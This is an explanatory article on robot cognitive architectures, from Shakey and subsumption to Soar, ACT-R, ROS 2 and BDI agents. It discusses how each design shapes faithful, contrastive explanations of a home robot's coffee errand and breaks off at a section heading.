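# Cognitive architectures for robots and how to make them explainable

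## What a robot's cognitive architecture is, and what it means to explain one

A robot's cognitive architecture is the fixed arrangement of perception, memory, reasoning and motor control that turns what the robot senses into what it does. The term comes from artificial intelligence and cognitive psychology, where researchers since the 1970s have tried to build programs that can reason about many kinds of task instead of excelling at one. Some of those programs have since controlled robots. Explainable robotics, a younger field, studies how people can find out why a robot acted as it did. The explanations they can get depend on how the robot's builders put it together.

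### Architecture, knowledge and plumbing

Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, treat an agent's architecture as whatever stays constant over time and across tasks. This includes its short-term and long-term memories, the format of their contents, and the processes that use and change those contents, including learning. The contents themselves are not part of the architecture, so a robot that learns the mugs have moved to the top shelf still has the same architecture. Langley and colleagues compare this to the architecture of a building, whose foundations and rooms stay the same when the furniture changes, and to that of a computer, which runs many programs on one design. *Some Epistemological Problems with the Knowledge Level in Cognitive Architectures* (2015) criticizes this lack of content, describing architectures as "general structures without a general content"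 for which builders have to supply the knowledge task by task.

The line between an architecture and its contents can be hard to draw. Some architectures fix what others leave to learning, just as some buildings, Langley and colleagues remark, have shelves built into the walls. The line matters for explanation because the same failure can have its cause on either side. A robot that cannot find the coffee may lack the information that the pot is by the stove, which its owner can supply in a sentence. Or it may have no memory that can keep such information from one errand to the next, in which case telling it will not help.

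Some writers define the term more narrowly. *Thoughts on Architecture* (2023) cites a definition of a cognitive architecture as a hypothesis about the fixed structures and processes that produce a mind, natural or artificial. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, argues that many frameworks don't deserve the name because a cognitive architecture has to make strong assumptions about how a mind represents and processes things. But the builder of a home robot doesn't need a theory of the human mind, so for robots it is enough to use the term in its wider sense, to mean the fixed components of an agent and the rules by which they work together. A module is a component with a defined job and defined inputs and outputs, such as one for navigation or task planning.

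Modules exchange data through software that is neither architecture in this sense nor knowledge. In research, the usual choice is the Robot Operating System (ROS). *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) points out that ROS is not an operating system, despite its name, and does not count it as strictly part of what makes a robot autonomous. *Robot Operating System 2* (Macenski, Foote and colleagues, 2022) refers to this layer as the plumbing. One module publishes messages under a named topic, such as the robot's estimated position, and any other module can subscribe. A developer can also subscribe, to watch the messages without changing anything in the robot. This helps with reconstructing an errand, but the messages may show that the planner ordered a return to the living room at 8:04 without showing why.

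### From a camera image to a motor command

Suppose a woman asks her home robot to fetch coffee from the kitchen. The robot rolls up to the counter and its camera takes a picture.

Gammelli and colleagues divide what happens next into seeing, thinking and acting. The picture starts as a grid of numbers, which a detector turns into a short list of objects, such as a kettle, a toaster and a mug, with their positions. Other software combines this list with earlier images and feedback from the motors to estimate where the robot and the objects are. A decision module uses that estimate to choose the next step. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) describes how two long-lived architectures make this choice. Perception writes its results into a working memory, which also holds the current goals, and the architecture selects a single action whose conditions match the memory's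 contents. For example, a rule might be to grasp the mug if the goal is coffee and a full mug is within reach. A motion planner then computes a path for the arm, and a controller converts the path into motor commands and corrects them as the joint sensors register small errors. The gripper closes, the next picture shows whether it is holding a mug, and the cycle begins again.

In real robots, the steps of this cycle seldom run one after another. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a small drone whose object detector runs about 30 times a second, while the map updates about twice, the trajectory planner runs about 10 times and the flight controller often around 200 times, each using the latest output available from the others. A robot can therefore act on a map that is half a second old. Explaining a single movement may require knowing what data each module held at that instant, not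 just what was in front of the camera.

Not every robot has these modules. A policy maps what a robot observes to what it does, and engineers can train one end to end, as a single piece that turns sensor data into motor commands. The best-known examples are vision-language-action models (VLAs), neural networks that take camera images and a verbal instruction and output robot motions. Gammelli and colleagues maintain that such a robot must still see, think and act to some degree. But an engineer has no place to look up what the robot saw, and the list with the mug on it may not exist in the network as a list.

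### The robot comes back without the coffee

Four minutes later the robot returns to the living room with an empty gripper, and the woman asks why.

She may be asking for a cause, or for a reason, meaning a rule or goal the robot acted on. The cause might be that a chair blocked the kitchen door. Or perhaps the door was open and the pot was full, but the robot has a rule against carrying hot liquid while a child is in the hallway. Unlike the chair, which would have stopped any robot of that size, the rule stops only a robot that has it. Both kinds of answer often apply to the same errand. The chair explains why the route failed, and a rule explains why the robot then turned back instead of waiting.

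The person asking may also have a contrast in mind. *Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* (2026) adopts Hilton's view that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than". Someone who asks why a vehicle took road A presumably means rather than some other road, and if the other road would have taken longer, the answer is the time saved. When a robot sent for coffee comes back with nothing, the answer depends on the contrast. It didn't bring coffee because the pot was empty, it didn't bring tea because the request didn't mention tea, and it didn't brew a fresh pot because its planner has no such action. Each of these answers may be true but useless to a person who had one of the other contrasts in mind.

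For a robot that plans, a program can answer a contrastive question. *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026) describes how the program turns the questioner's alternative into constraints on the planning problem, solves the problem again, and uses the new plan to build the explanation. If brewing a fresh pot is possible but takes twenty minutes longer, that difference between the two plans answers the woman's question. The same review separates local questions, about a specific decision at a given time, from global ones, about how the robot decides in general.

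Behind most such questions stands an expectation. The user has a rough plan of her own, as *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) observes, and asks why a step she expected is missing or why another step has taken its place. *Explainable Autonomous Robots* (2021) puts this into symbols. If π is the robot's policy and π̂ an alternative to it, the questions take the form "why π?" or "why not π̂?", and they arise when the policy that the user attributes to the robot differs from the one it has. On this account an explanation does its work when it brings the first closer to the second. (One could also close the gap from the other end, by changing the robot's plans to suit the user.)

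Finally, she or a technician may want to find a fault to repair. *Why did I fail?* (2022) separates this from asking why the robot chose its plan. A sensible plan to grasp the mug may have failed because of some feature of the mug. In *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots*, Sado, Loo and colleagues (2022) trace differences between what was planned and what happened to flawed knowledge of the domain, inaccurate perception, or a factor that the agent did not observe. In the kitchen, these might be a map that puts the coffee machine in the wrong room, a detector that mistakes a black mug for a shadow, or her husband having already drunk the coffee.

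The right explanation also depends on who is asking. The woman on the sofa wants one sentence, preferably one she can act on, such as "A chair is in the way." An engineer wants to know which module produced the wrong output, and from what inputs, to reproduce the failure. *Explaining Explaining*, by Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, distinguishes earning end users' trust from helping developers. If the robot has, say, scalded a child, an accident investigator needs to know the order of events, from unaltered records, and whether the robot would do the same again. She cannot simply accept the robot's own account, because it is part of what she has to examine.

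People have many questions for robots besides why-questions. *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?* (Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues, 2025) collects questions that people would put to household robots, including what the robot did, what it can do, and how it would handle a situation that has not yet come up.

### Plausible and false

The field's terms are not used consistently, so a few need defining. A component is interpretable if a person can follow its working directly, as with a set of ten short rules. An explanation is an account of a robot's behaviour that answers a particular person's question, and a robot is explainable if the robot itself, or someone with access to it, can give such accounts. A robot is transparent if true information about how it works and why it acted is available to those entitled to it. Sado and colleagues use "transparency" more narrowly, for internal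 workings that an observer can readily follow from sensory input to final decision. The wider sense is useful because it separates transparency from interpretability. A robot that runs on ten short rules is interpretable, but it is not transparent to its owner if the manufacturer keeps the rules secret. A manufacturer that publishes every number inside a neural network hides nothing, but the owner still cannot tell why her robot came back without the coffee.

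An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the action. Suppose a woman sends a robot to the kitchen for coffee. Its detector misses a black mug on a black counter, its planner records that there is no coffee, and the robot leaves. The door swings shut behind it. When she asks why it brought nothing, its speech program replies that the kitchen door is closed. She looks and sees that it is, so she accepts the reply. But the explanation is unfaithful because the robot failed to detect the mug before the door closed, and propping the door open would not fix the detector.

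Wachowiak and colleagues warn that a large language model answering questions about a robot without the robot's logs may confabulate, producing statistically likely sentences that have no connection to what the robot did.

An explanation can be faithful to the robot's decision without being true about the kitchen. A reply that the robot had found no coffee would have been faithful even though coffee was there, since the robot went back because of that mistaken record. The reply about the door was true, but it was not faithful to the decision. So the woman cannot test an explanation for faithfulness by inspecting her kitchen; somebody has to look at the process that led to the decision.

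Builders can try to get a faithful explanation from a robot in broadly two ways. They can have an interpretable component make the decision, so that the explanation reports what that component did. For example, the planner's record shows no coffee, and a rule tells the robot to return if the object is absent. Or they can use post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method produces an account after the decision. The separation matters more than the timing, since a robot that reads back the rule it applied also explains itself afterward, but it draws on the component that made the choice. Sado and colleagues note that post-hoc methods can explain a decision without following the reasoning that led to it. Engineers can therefore use these methods on many different robots, but critics distrust them for the same reason. Nirenburg and colleagues quote the verdict that such rationales are "not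 necessarily the actual reasons" behind a system's output, and they conclude that builders should base an agent's reasoning on explicit knowledge wherever explanation matters.

This conclusion seems stronger than its premise allows. A post-hoc account need not give the actual reasons, but it still can, and an explainer with complete logs of the errand might well report the missed mug. Building in readability from the start also doesn't make everything explainable. In the demonstration that Nirenburg and colleagues describe, two simulated robots search an apartment for lost keys and display their "thoughts" in English. However, they reason in a formal language, so the English display is faithful only if it renders that reasoning accurately. A separate layer relies on data-driven tools to recognise objects and steer the search, and the display does not attempt to cover how that layer moves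 the robots. A home robot built this way could faithfully report that it searched the counter and found nothing, but its readable reasoning would not explain why its machine-learned perception overlooked the mug.

### Where the readable parts should sit

Builders disagree about where in a robot to put the parts that a person can read. Some put them in the decision maker itself, which should choose its actions by explicit rules, goals or plans. Others let the modules be learned and opaque, as long as people can read what the modules pass to each other, such as a list of objects or a written plan. A third group would leave the robot as it is and attach component explainers, programs that each answer questions about one module. A fourth group accepts a single large learned policy and looks for something readable inside it, either in a reasoning trace (the text that a model writes before it acts)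 or in the activations (the numbers that the network computes while it processes an input).

These views differ on whether the readable part determines what the robot does or something else produces its actions. They also differ on how much performance a robot loses when its builders insist on readable parts, and on whether an explanation helps the woman on the sofa understand and handle the robot better.

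## How robot architectures are arranged

Roboticists have arranged perception, planning and motor control in several ways since the 1960s. A robot sent for coffee has to plan ahead, because the kitchen may be two rooms away, but it also has to stop at once if a child runs in front of it. Planning is too slow for an emergency stop, so much of the disagreement among designers has been about where planning belongs in the architecture. Their choice also affects what a person can learn from the robot during the task.

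### One world model and one plan

In the oldest arrangement, sense-plan-act, sensors feed a single model of the world, a planner uses that model and a goal to make a plan, and an executive carries out the plan. The classic example is Shakey, a wheeled robot that the research institute SRI developed between 1966 and 1972. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) reprints the main parts of the project's reports. Shakey moved among plain boxes and wedges, which the researchers painted red, grey or white so its camera could pick them out.

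Shakey's world model was a list of statements in formal logic that gave the robot's position in feet, the room each object was in, and whether each door was open. An experimenter could query the list from a teletype. For example, the command FETCH with the pattern (INROOM $ R1), in which the dollar sign matches anything, returned every object listed in room R1. The planner, a program called STRIPS, used these same statements as its premises without translation, so the experimenter could read the information the robot planned from.

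STRIPS searched for a chain of actions that would turn the current model into one where the goal held. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) describe its output as a sequence of preprogrammed actions. Each action has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that hold afterwards, which makes many why-questions easy to answer. For example, the robot goes to the hall door because it has to be next to the door to pass through it, and it passes through because the pot is on the other side.

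But the model described only the present. When a door opened, the REPLACE command deleted the statement that it was closed and added one that it was open. Anyone asking about the errand afterwards would have needed a separate log of the model's contents at the time. The robot's position was also unavailable during a movement, because the program that answered such queries waited until the current roll or turn had ended.

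*On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) explains why many roboticists gave up on sense-plan-act in the 1980s. The world can change while the planner is working, and if one step has an unexpected outcome, the robot may carry out the later steps in a situation they don't fit. This criticism only partly applies to Shakey. Its touch sensors could halt it, and its preprogrammed actions included some error correction. Its executive, PLANEX, also compared the current state of the world with the conditions for each coming step, according to the Williams College lecture notes *Development of STRIPS for real-world robotics*. But Shakey did this checking slowly, in rooms that its builders had simplified.

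### Layers that override one another

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) divides a robot's control system by behaviour. In its subsumption architecture, each layer connects sensors to motors for one kind of behaviour, such as avoiding objects, and a higher layer can override the layers below it. Brooks's first robot of this kind, later known as Allen, had a ring of twelve sonars.

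Allen's lowest layer kept it from hitting things. One module treated every sonar echo as a force that pushed the robot away and weakened with the square of the distance, then added up the forces. If the total was large, another module turned the robot and drove it away. A third sent a halt signal whenever something was straight ahead. With this layer alone, Allen moved to an open space and stayed there until somebody came near, and two people could herd it through a doorway. A second layer made it wander by choosing a new heading every ten seconds or so and adjusting that heading to avoid obstacles. The third layer looked for a corridor of free space and steered along it, suppressing the wandering. Brooks had not finished this layer, and he used a sonar-based corridor finder because the final version of the vision module was not ready.

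The rules in these modules are short and readable. Each module is a finite state machine, a program that moves between a few named states, and Brooks never needed more than sixteen states for one. While Allen is moving, a person could read the total force on it, its current heading and whether the halt signal is on. The two lower layers do not store a goal. The third stores a sort of goal, an angle to turn and a distance to travel, but has no record of what is at that spot or why the robot should go there. Brooks planned further layers that would build maps, identify objects and carry out plans. Without something like them, a robot of this kind might reach the kitchen without storing any information about coffee that it could report.

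Sonar errors sometimes made the robot Allen choose a destination behind a wall. It drove toward the wall until the pull of the destination and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out, then stopped because the module that combined them no longer issued a heading. A few seconds later, another module detected that the robot was idle and started a search for a new corridor. No module had compared the old destination with a new one, so an observer's account that Allen gave up and tried somewhere else would describe the behaviour well but not explain it faithfully.

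Examining one module at a time can also mislead. A lower layer keeps running while a higher one overrides it, so the lower layer may issue turn commands that never reach the wheels. Modules also lose messages, because each input holds only the latest one and a new message overwrites any that the module hasn't read yet. Brooks notes that this happens quite often. A log of everything the modules sent would therefore include messages the robot never acted on.

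Subsumption robots were fast, and Gat recalls them "zipping around the lab" while their rivals were still planning. But they had trouble with longer tasks. Herbert, the most ambitious of them, collected soda cans in an office, but Gat found no record of it completing a retrieval without a mistake. Gat cites two engineers, Hartley and Pipitone, who found that higher layers interfered so much with the internals of lower ones that a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning the whole controller. Anyone reading the controller has a similar problem, because understanding one module requires knowing everything that can interfere with it.

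A small robot called Tooth, finished in 1989, avoided some of this because its higher layers advised the lower ones instead of replacing their results. It picked up styrofoam coffee cups and carried them to a light bulb in many dozens of trials without failing, though its task was easier than Herbert's. Tooth could do nothing else unless somebody rewrote its program.

### Reaction, sequence and deliberation

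Around 1990, at least three research groups arrived at much the same compromise. According to Gat, the earliest description is in James Firby's 1989 doctoral thesis. In the terms of Gat's own version, ATLANTIS, a controller runs simple behaviours, such as following a wall, in a tight loop between sensors and motors. A deliberator does the slow work, such as planning a route. Between them, a sequencer chooses which behaviour the controller should run and switches to another when the situation requires it.

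The layers differ in the kind of memory they keep. The controller keeps almost none, the sequencer records what has happened, and the deliberator makes predictions. A person with questions about the coffee errand could therefore check the sequencer's memory, which would show that the robot had already tried the hall door, and the deliberator's plan, if there was one, which would show that the robot planned to go round through the dining room.

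A robot does not always have a plan for its whole task that a person can read. In 3T, a three-layer design that grew out of Firby's work, the deliberator gives the sequencer a plan to execute. In ATLANTIS, the sequencer controls the robot's activity and usually requests specific information from the deliberator, such as a path between two points. The rest of the task is then written into the sequencer's program, so someone who wants to know what the robot will do after the next step has to read that program.

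Gat also asks that every behaviour in the controller detect its own failures. No behaviour can succeed every time, but if it signals that it has failed, the other layers can try to recover. This is also useful for explanation, because the robot registers the failure when it happens and does not have to reconstruct it later.

Gat's example is Alfred, a robot that entered a 1993 contest event called "deliver the coffee". It had to find a coffeepot in a maze and take it to a given place. It had a map of the maze but not its own position in it. Alfred drove to the nearest object and followed its surface for two metres to make sure it was a wall. It then kept following the wall and recorded each turn, while the deliberator compared the sequence of turns with the map. Once the sequence matched only one place, Alfred could work out its position and began to search the places where the pot might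 be. It was the only robot to complete the event, although it had no sensor that could detect a coffeepot and somebody had to tell it when one was near. One person wrote all the code for the contest in three days.

The recorded turns are a good example of a readable record that the robot also used to work out its position. If someone had asked why Alfred placed itself in a certain corridor, the list of turns would have been the true answer, and anyone with the map could have checked it.

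The layers were less neatly separated in practice. When Alfred hit something, its motors kept pushing against it, so Gat put the code for backing away in the controller, where it would run fastest, although in principle it belonged in the sequencer. An explanation drawn only from the sequencer would have left out these retreats. The sequencer's language also matters. Firby's is restricted enough for an automatic planner to use as a notation for plans. Gat's later one extends a general-purpose programming language, which makes it more convenient to write in but, he concedes, harder to analyse.

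The division into slow and fast parts is still used. PRS, one of the sequencing languages Gat lists, is an ancestor of today's BDI agents, and some current robot models pair a slow planner with a fast learned policy. But Gat admits that the scheme largely leaves out sensor processing, learning and world modelling, so it doesn't help explain why a robot overlooked a mug.

### One decision in Soar

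While roboticists were working on reliable movement, other researchers were building cognitive architectures. *Systematic Integration of Cognitive and Robotic Architectures*, by Scheutz, Harris and Schermerhorn, describes how robotics research turned away from higher-level cognition in favour of doing simple tasks robustly, which left a gap between the two fields. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created the cognitive architecture Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s as a basis for general intelligence. It first controlled a robot arm in 1991.

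Soar represents the current situation as symbols in a working memory and stores its knowledge of how to act as if-then rules. Suppose the coffee robot has reached the kitchen. Its working memory contains symbols for the goal of bringing coffee, a full pot, a blue mug next to the pot, a white mug at the far end of the counter, and an empty gripper.

All the rules whose conditions match this memory fire at the same time. They propose operators, which are candidates for the next action, and can also assign preferences among them. Here one rule proposes picking up any empty mug in view, and it produces two operators because there are two mugs. A fixed decision procedure then uses the preferences to select an operator. If a rule had marked one operator as better, Soar would select it. No rule has, so the robot has reached an impasse, in Soar's terminology.

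Soar responds by setting up a subgoal of breaking the tie and a separate workspace for pursuing it. Rules and operators work the same way in that workspace. Soar might simulate each choice, count the movements needed to fill the mug, and find that the blue one takes fewer. It then adds a preference for the blue mug to the main working memory. This resolves the impasse, so Soar deletes the workspace, and further rules turn the selected operator into commands for the arm.

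At this point an engineer can follow nearly everything, including which actions the robot considered, why it paused and what determined its choice. If the woman who sent the robot asks why it took the blue mug, there is a true and simple answer.

Soar then learns from the episode by chunking. It traces which facts in the main working memory the result depended on and makes them the conditions of a new rule. The rule might be to prefer a mug next to the pot over one further away. The next morning that rule fires immediately, so there is no impasse and the robot reaches for the blue mug without comparing anything. The rule is still readable, but the comparison that justified it is gone, so the robot can't use the rule to tell the woman why it matters that the mug is next to the pot. A builder who wants the robot to explain this must save the workspace before Soar deletes it.

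Soar has an episodic memory that automatically stores snapshots of working memory, which can help a robot answer questions about the past. A robot that returned without coffee could retrieve the snapshot from the kitchen and find that it contained no mug. Shakey's model could not provide such a record. However, Soar keeps its rules in a different memory, so a snapshot alone does not show which rules fired. Alongside symbols, Soar also uses numerical preferences, which it can adjust by reinforcement learning to raise the value of choices that have led to reward. A robot that picks a mug because of such a value may have no reason to give except that the value was higher.

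### Memories with numbers attached

Numbers play a much larger part in ACT-R, which John Anderson and his colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon to model human thinking, including its delays and mistakes. Ritter, Tehranchi and Oury (2018), in *ACT-R*, call it a hybrid architecture, and the numerical part is one half. Trafton, Hiatt and colleagues, in *ACT-R/E*, adapted it for robots at the US Naval Research Laboratory, mainly to give a robot a model of its human teammates so that it could, for example, expect them to forget things. They say its strength is "modeling cognition, not optimality", and that a robot should use ordinary mapping software to find its way around.

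The symbolic half is easy to read. ACT-R holds information in a few buffers of limited capacity, such as one for the current goal, one for what the robot is looking at and one for the fact it has just retrieved from memory. Rules match against the buffers' contents, and only one rule fires at a time. On the coffee errand, the goal buffer might contain "bring coffee" while the retrieval buffer is empty, and a rule for that situation requests the pot's location from memory. Once the location is in the retrieval buffer, another rule sends the robot there. An engineer could follow the errand by printing the contents of every buffer at each step.

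But the robot may have more than one memory that fits the request. Which one it retrieves depends on activation, a number that ACT-R attaches to each stored fact. The base level of activation reflects how often and how recently the robot has used the fact:

B = ln(t₁⁻ᵈ + t₂⁻ᵈ + … + tₙ⁻ᵈ)

Each t is the time in seconds since one use of the fact, and d is the decay rate, which modellers usually set to 0.5. Each use adds to the sum, and its contribution shrinks over time.

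Suppose the robot has two memories of where the coffeepot is. It has used "by the stove" three times, 100, 400 and 2,500 seconds ago, and "on the dining table" once, 25 seconds ago. With d at 0.5, each use contributes one divided by the square root of its age. The table shows the results now and ten minutes later, if the robot uses neither memory in between.

| Memory | Activation now | Activation ten minutes later |
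|---|---|---|
| By the stove | ln(0.10 + 0.05 + 0.02) = −1.77 | ln(0.0378 + 0.0316 + 0.0180) = −2.44 |
| On the dining table | ln(0.20) = −1.61 | ln(0.04) = −3.22 |

If the robot queries its memory for the pot's location now, it goes to the dining table. If someone delays it for ten minutes first, it goes to the stove, although it has learned nothing new about the pot. A person can read the rule it follows in both cases, "go to where the pot is", but the rule doesn't explain why the robot went to one place rather than the other.

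In this small case the arithmetic explains it. But a robot that has been in a house for a year will have used some facts thousands of times, and the full activation also includes context and random noise. Whatever is in the buffers raises the activation of related facts, and Trafton and colleagues add the noise because human memory is noisy. The two activations in the middle column differ by only 0.16, so a little noise could send the robot to the stove after all. If every matching fact has very low activation, the robot may retrieve none of them and come back without coffee, even though the pot's location is in its memory.

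ACT-R/E extends the contextual boost to sight and movement. Seeing a coffee cup can raise the activation of the grasp the robot has used on cups before. In *Cognition for action*, Harrison and Trafton used this mechanism to reproduce, in simulation and on a humanoid robot, a finding from human experiments that seeing an object primes a movement. Because the boost spreads automatically, the cup can influence the robot even when no rule mentions it, so someone who reads only the rules will miss the influence.

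The choice among rules is numerical too. Each rule has a utility, which is a learned estimate of how useful the rule is to fire, plus some noise. Trafton and colleagues used this to model how babies learn to follow another person's gaze. At first, the rule for looking where the caregiver was looking had a lower utility than the rule for looking at a random object. Occasionally, noise let the gaze-following rule fire anyway. It earned a reward more often than random looking did, so its utility slowly rose until it became the dominant rule. The model's accuracy was within the margins of error of data from infants between 6 and 11 months old, and a robot that learned this way could follow a person's gaze to objects in a room.

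Early in that training, if someone asks why the robot looked where the person was looking, naming the rule that fired is a faithful but incomplete answer. If they then ask why that rule fired instead of the stronger one, the faithful answer is that it was selected by chance. Saying that the robot was interested in what the person saw would be more satisfying, but false.

So even a symbolic architecture is only partly readable, though it is far less opaque than a large neural network. ACT-R computes its activations and utilities with published equations, and an engineer can log every value, including the noise, and work out afterwards exactly why one memory was retrieved instead of another. That calculation is correct but may be of little use to the woman on the sofa. Both halves of ACT-R also rely on the robot's vision software to recognise objects first, because the architecture doesn't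 process raw images itself.

### Messages between modules

Robots today often combine a planner from one of these arrangements with reactive controllers from another, and connect the parts through ROS 2, the current version of the Robot Operating System. Besides topics, ROS 2 has services, in which one module sends a request and another replies, and actions, for jobs that take time. An action consists of a goal, progress reports and a final result. On the coffee errand, the task planner might send the navigation module the coordinates of the kitchen counter as a goal, receive the remaining distance as the robot moves, and finally receive a result indicating success.

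A standard tool can record these messages with their times and play them back. Suppose an engineer does this after the robot returns with an empty gripper. She might find that at 8:03 the detector published a list that included a kettle and a toaster but no mug, and that four seconds later the planner ordered the robot back to the living room. If a mug was on the counter, she can conclude that the detector missed it.

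The recording will probably not show how close the detector came to reporting the mug. A detector typically scores each possible object and drops those below a threshold before it publishes anything. With a threshold of 0.50, the published message is the same whether the mug scored 0.48 or 0.01, though the two cases may need different fixes. Similarly, the planner's order does not list the alternatives it rejected, and the coordinates it sent to the navigation module do not show that the task involved coffee.

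The recording also does not prove which messages each module received. ROS 2 lets builders choose between reliable delivery and a faster "best effort" setting that can lose messages, as Allen's wires did. With the faster setting, the recorder may have saved a list of objects that never reached the planner.

Builders can fill many of these gaps by making the robot's components publish more information. The detector could send its rejected candidates and their scores, and the planner could include with each order the rule it applied. The usual message types have no field for a reason, so the builders would have to add one before the errand. The planner would also need to have decided by an identifiable rule.

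## Decisions made by explicit reasoning

Some researchers would require an identifiable rule for every important decision a robot makes. They think the part that chooses the robot's actions should reason in explicit symbols, such as the statement that the hall door is closed, and learned networks should have only narrow jobs, such as recognising objects in a camera image. If a home robot came back from the kitchen without coffee, an engineer could then look up the rule that sent it back and the stored statements the rule applied to.

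A robot that decides by explicit reasoning needs no post-hoc explanation, and the records of its reasoning are also useful after an accident or a near miss. *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2013) points out that somebody may then have to report what information the system had and what it was trying to achieve. Builders can also inspect the robot's rules before it moves, and sometimes prove that it will never make a particular choice.

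Nirenburg and colleagues consider it pointless to ask a robot exactly how it extends its arm, and they are willing to use machine learning for movement and raw perception. They do not use it to make decisions or to work out what a perception means.

### A rover with written plans

Robots that decide by explicit reasoning usually use a BDI agent, a program that chooses among written plans based on its explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Its beliefs are stored statements about the world, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is currently pursuing. Each plan has a triggering event, a condition and a list of steps. A robot programmed in Jason, one of several BDI platforms, adopts a plan when an event matches the plan's trigger and the robot's beliefs satisfy the plan's condition (*Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention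 Robots*, 2025).

*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell, 2022) presents a design for a whole robot built around such an agent. The robot's Central Executive contains a BDI agent, which makes the high-level decisions, and an explainer, which answers questions about them. Information in the robot normally passes through the Central Executive. Two other modules may exchange data directly to avoid a bottleneck, but only if the Central Executive receives the same data at the same time. The explainer stores raw sensor readings, the beliefs the agent derived from them, and a record of which event triggered which plan. An ordinary log of messages between modules would lack that record.

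Their example is a wheeled rover that patrols a store of low-level radioactive waste. It visits a series of waypoints and takes a radiation reading at each. It has to keep a set distance from the steel drums that hold the waste, and to avoid areas of high radiation if it can. Luckcuck and colleagues describe this behaviour in prose. In a simplified version of GWENDOLEN, one of the languages for writing BDI agents, two of the rover's plans might look like this:

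```
1.  +!visit(W)    : { ~B obstacle(W), ~B near_drum(W) }  ←  +heading(W), move_to(W)
2.  +obstacle(b)  : { B heading(b) }  ←  stop, -heading(b), +!visit(c)
```

The event comes before the colon, the condition is in curly brackets, and the steps follow the arrow. B marks a belief, the tilde means "not", and W can be any waypoint. Under the first plan, when the rover acquires the goal of visiting a waypoint, it records its heading and sets off, provided it does not believe that an obstacle is in the way or that the waypoint is too near a drum. Under the second, if the rover comes to believe that there is an obstacle ahead while it is heading to Waypoint B, it stops, deletes the heading and adopts the goal of visiting Waypoint C. Another plan would have the rover take the reading on arrival.

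Luckcuck and colleagues have not built any of this. They call their work a vision paper and list implementation as the main work remaining, so the rover's answers in the paper are what they expect such a machine to produce.

### Why it went to C instead of B

The rover sets out from Waypoint A for B, its sensors register an obstacle, and it goes to C. An operator asks why.

*The “Why did you do that?” Button* (Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) describes a prototype that answers simple why-questions about GWENDOLEN programs. It stores an event each time the program adopts a goal, finds that a plan's condition holds, selects a plan or acts. To answer a question, it starts at the action and works backwards through these events. Applied to the rover, it would find that the rover moved to C because it had selected the first plan, which contains the move. The rover selected that plan because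 it had the goal of visiting C and knew of no obstacle or drum that ruled C out. It had that goal because it had selected the second plan after coming to believe, on its way to B, that there was an obstacle ahead. That belief came from perception, where the chain ends.

Few operators want the whole chain, so by default the prototype stops at the reason for selecting a plan, and the user can click part of the answer to get the next link. A dictionary written by the programmer turns terms such as obstacle(b) into English. Koeman and colleagues also tried the method on a program that guides a drone between the legs of an oil rig. The developers thought the answers would be useful to the experts who fly such drones, but nobody had formally tested this.

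Luckcuck and colleagues would have the rover answer that its sensors indicate an obstacle between A and B, and that it is not supposed to collide with obstacles. The first part comes straight from the stored events. The second appears nowhere in the two plans above, which contain the instructions to stop and divert but not the reason for them. The programmer knew the reason when she wrote the second plan, but for the rover to give it faithfully, she would also have to store the rule against collisions and make the rover's choice depend on it.

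The operator also asked about C *instead of B*, and the 2019 prototype does not deal with contrasts. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, supplies a method, and his example happens to be an agent that fetches coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from a kitchen, for which it needs a staff card. It can get better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, if she is in, or good but expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. Suppose it picks up its own staff card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks why it picked up its own card, the full answer has six parts:

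- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- Ann was not in her office.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

If the question is why the agent took its own card instead of a colleague's, only the second and fifth parts of the full answer remain. Winikoff arranges the agent's goals and plans as a tree and finds the point where the two actions branch. Anything above that point applies equally to both actions, so it cannot explain the choice between them. In 1,000 randomly generated trees, the median length of the contrastive answers stayed roughly the same once the full answers exceeded ten parts.

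Winikoff's program infers the preferences in these answers from the agent's choices. If the agent had money for the shop but went to the kitchen, the program records a preference for kitchen coffee. But by default, GWENDOLEN takes the first suitable plan in the order the programmer wrote them. Winikoff therefore lets builders mark a choice as ordered, which leaves preferences out of the answer. If a builder forgets to do this, the robot's explanation will cite a preference for kitchen coffee even when it chose the kitchen only because that plan was listed first.

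### Why it cannot go to X

An inspector visiting the store wants to know whether the rover would break a safety rule if someone told it to. She picks Waypoint X, which is close to a drum, and asks why the rover can't go there.

Stored events can't be used to answer this question, because the rover has never tried to go to Waypoint X. Luckcuck and colleagues propose a dry run. The explainer passes the instruction "go to Waypoint X" to the agent, which looks for a plan that would carry it out. It finds the first of the two plans above and tests its condition. The condition fails because the rover's map shows X too close to a drum. The explainer reports which part of the condition failed and where the rover got the belief that made it fail. The rover can then reply that its map shows X closer to a drum than it is allowed to go.

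Existing BDI languages would need modification for this, since the explainer has to start the agent's reasoning and get the result. The dry run also must not activate the motors. Otherwise, a rover asked why it can't visit a safe waypoint might drive there. Luckcuck and colleagues cite *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) as a precedent, which explores a component that lets an agent assess the consequences of its actions before it takes them. They also suggest dry runs in simulation before connecting the agent to a robot.

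### Proving that a choice never happens

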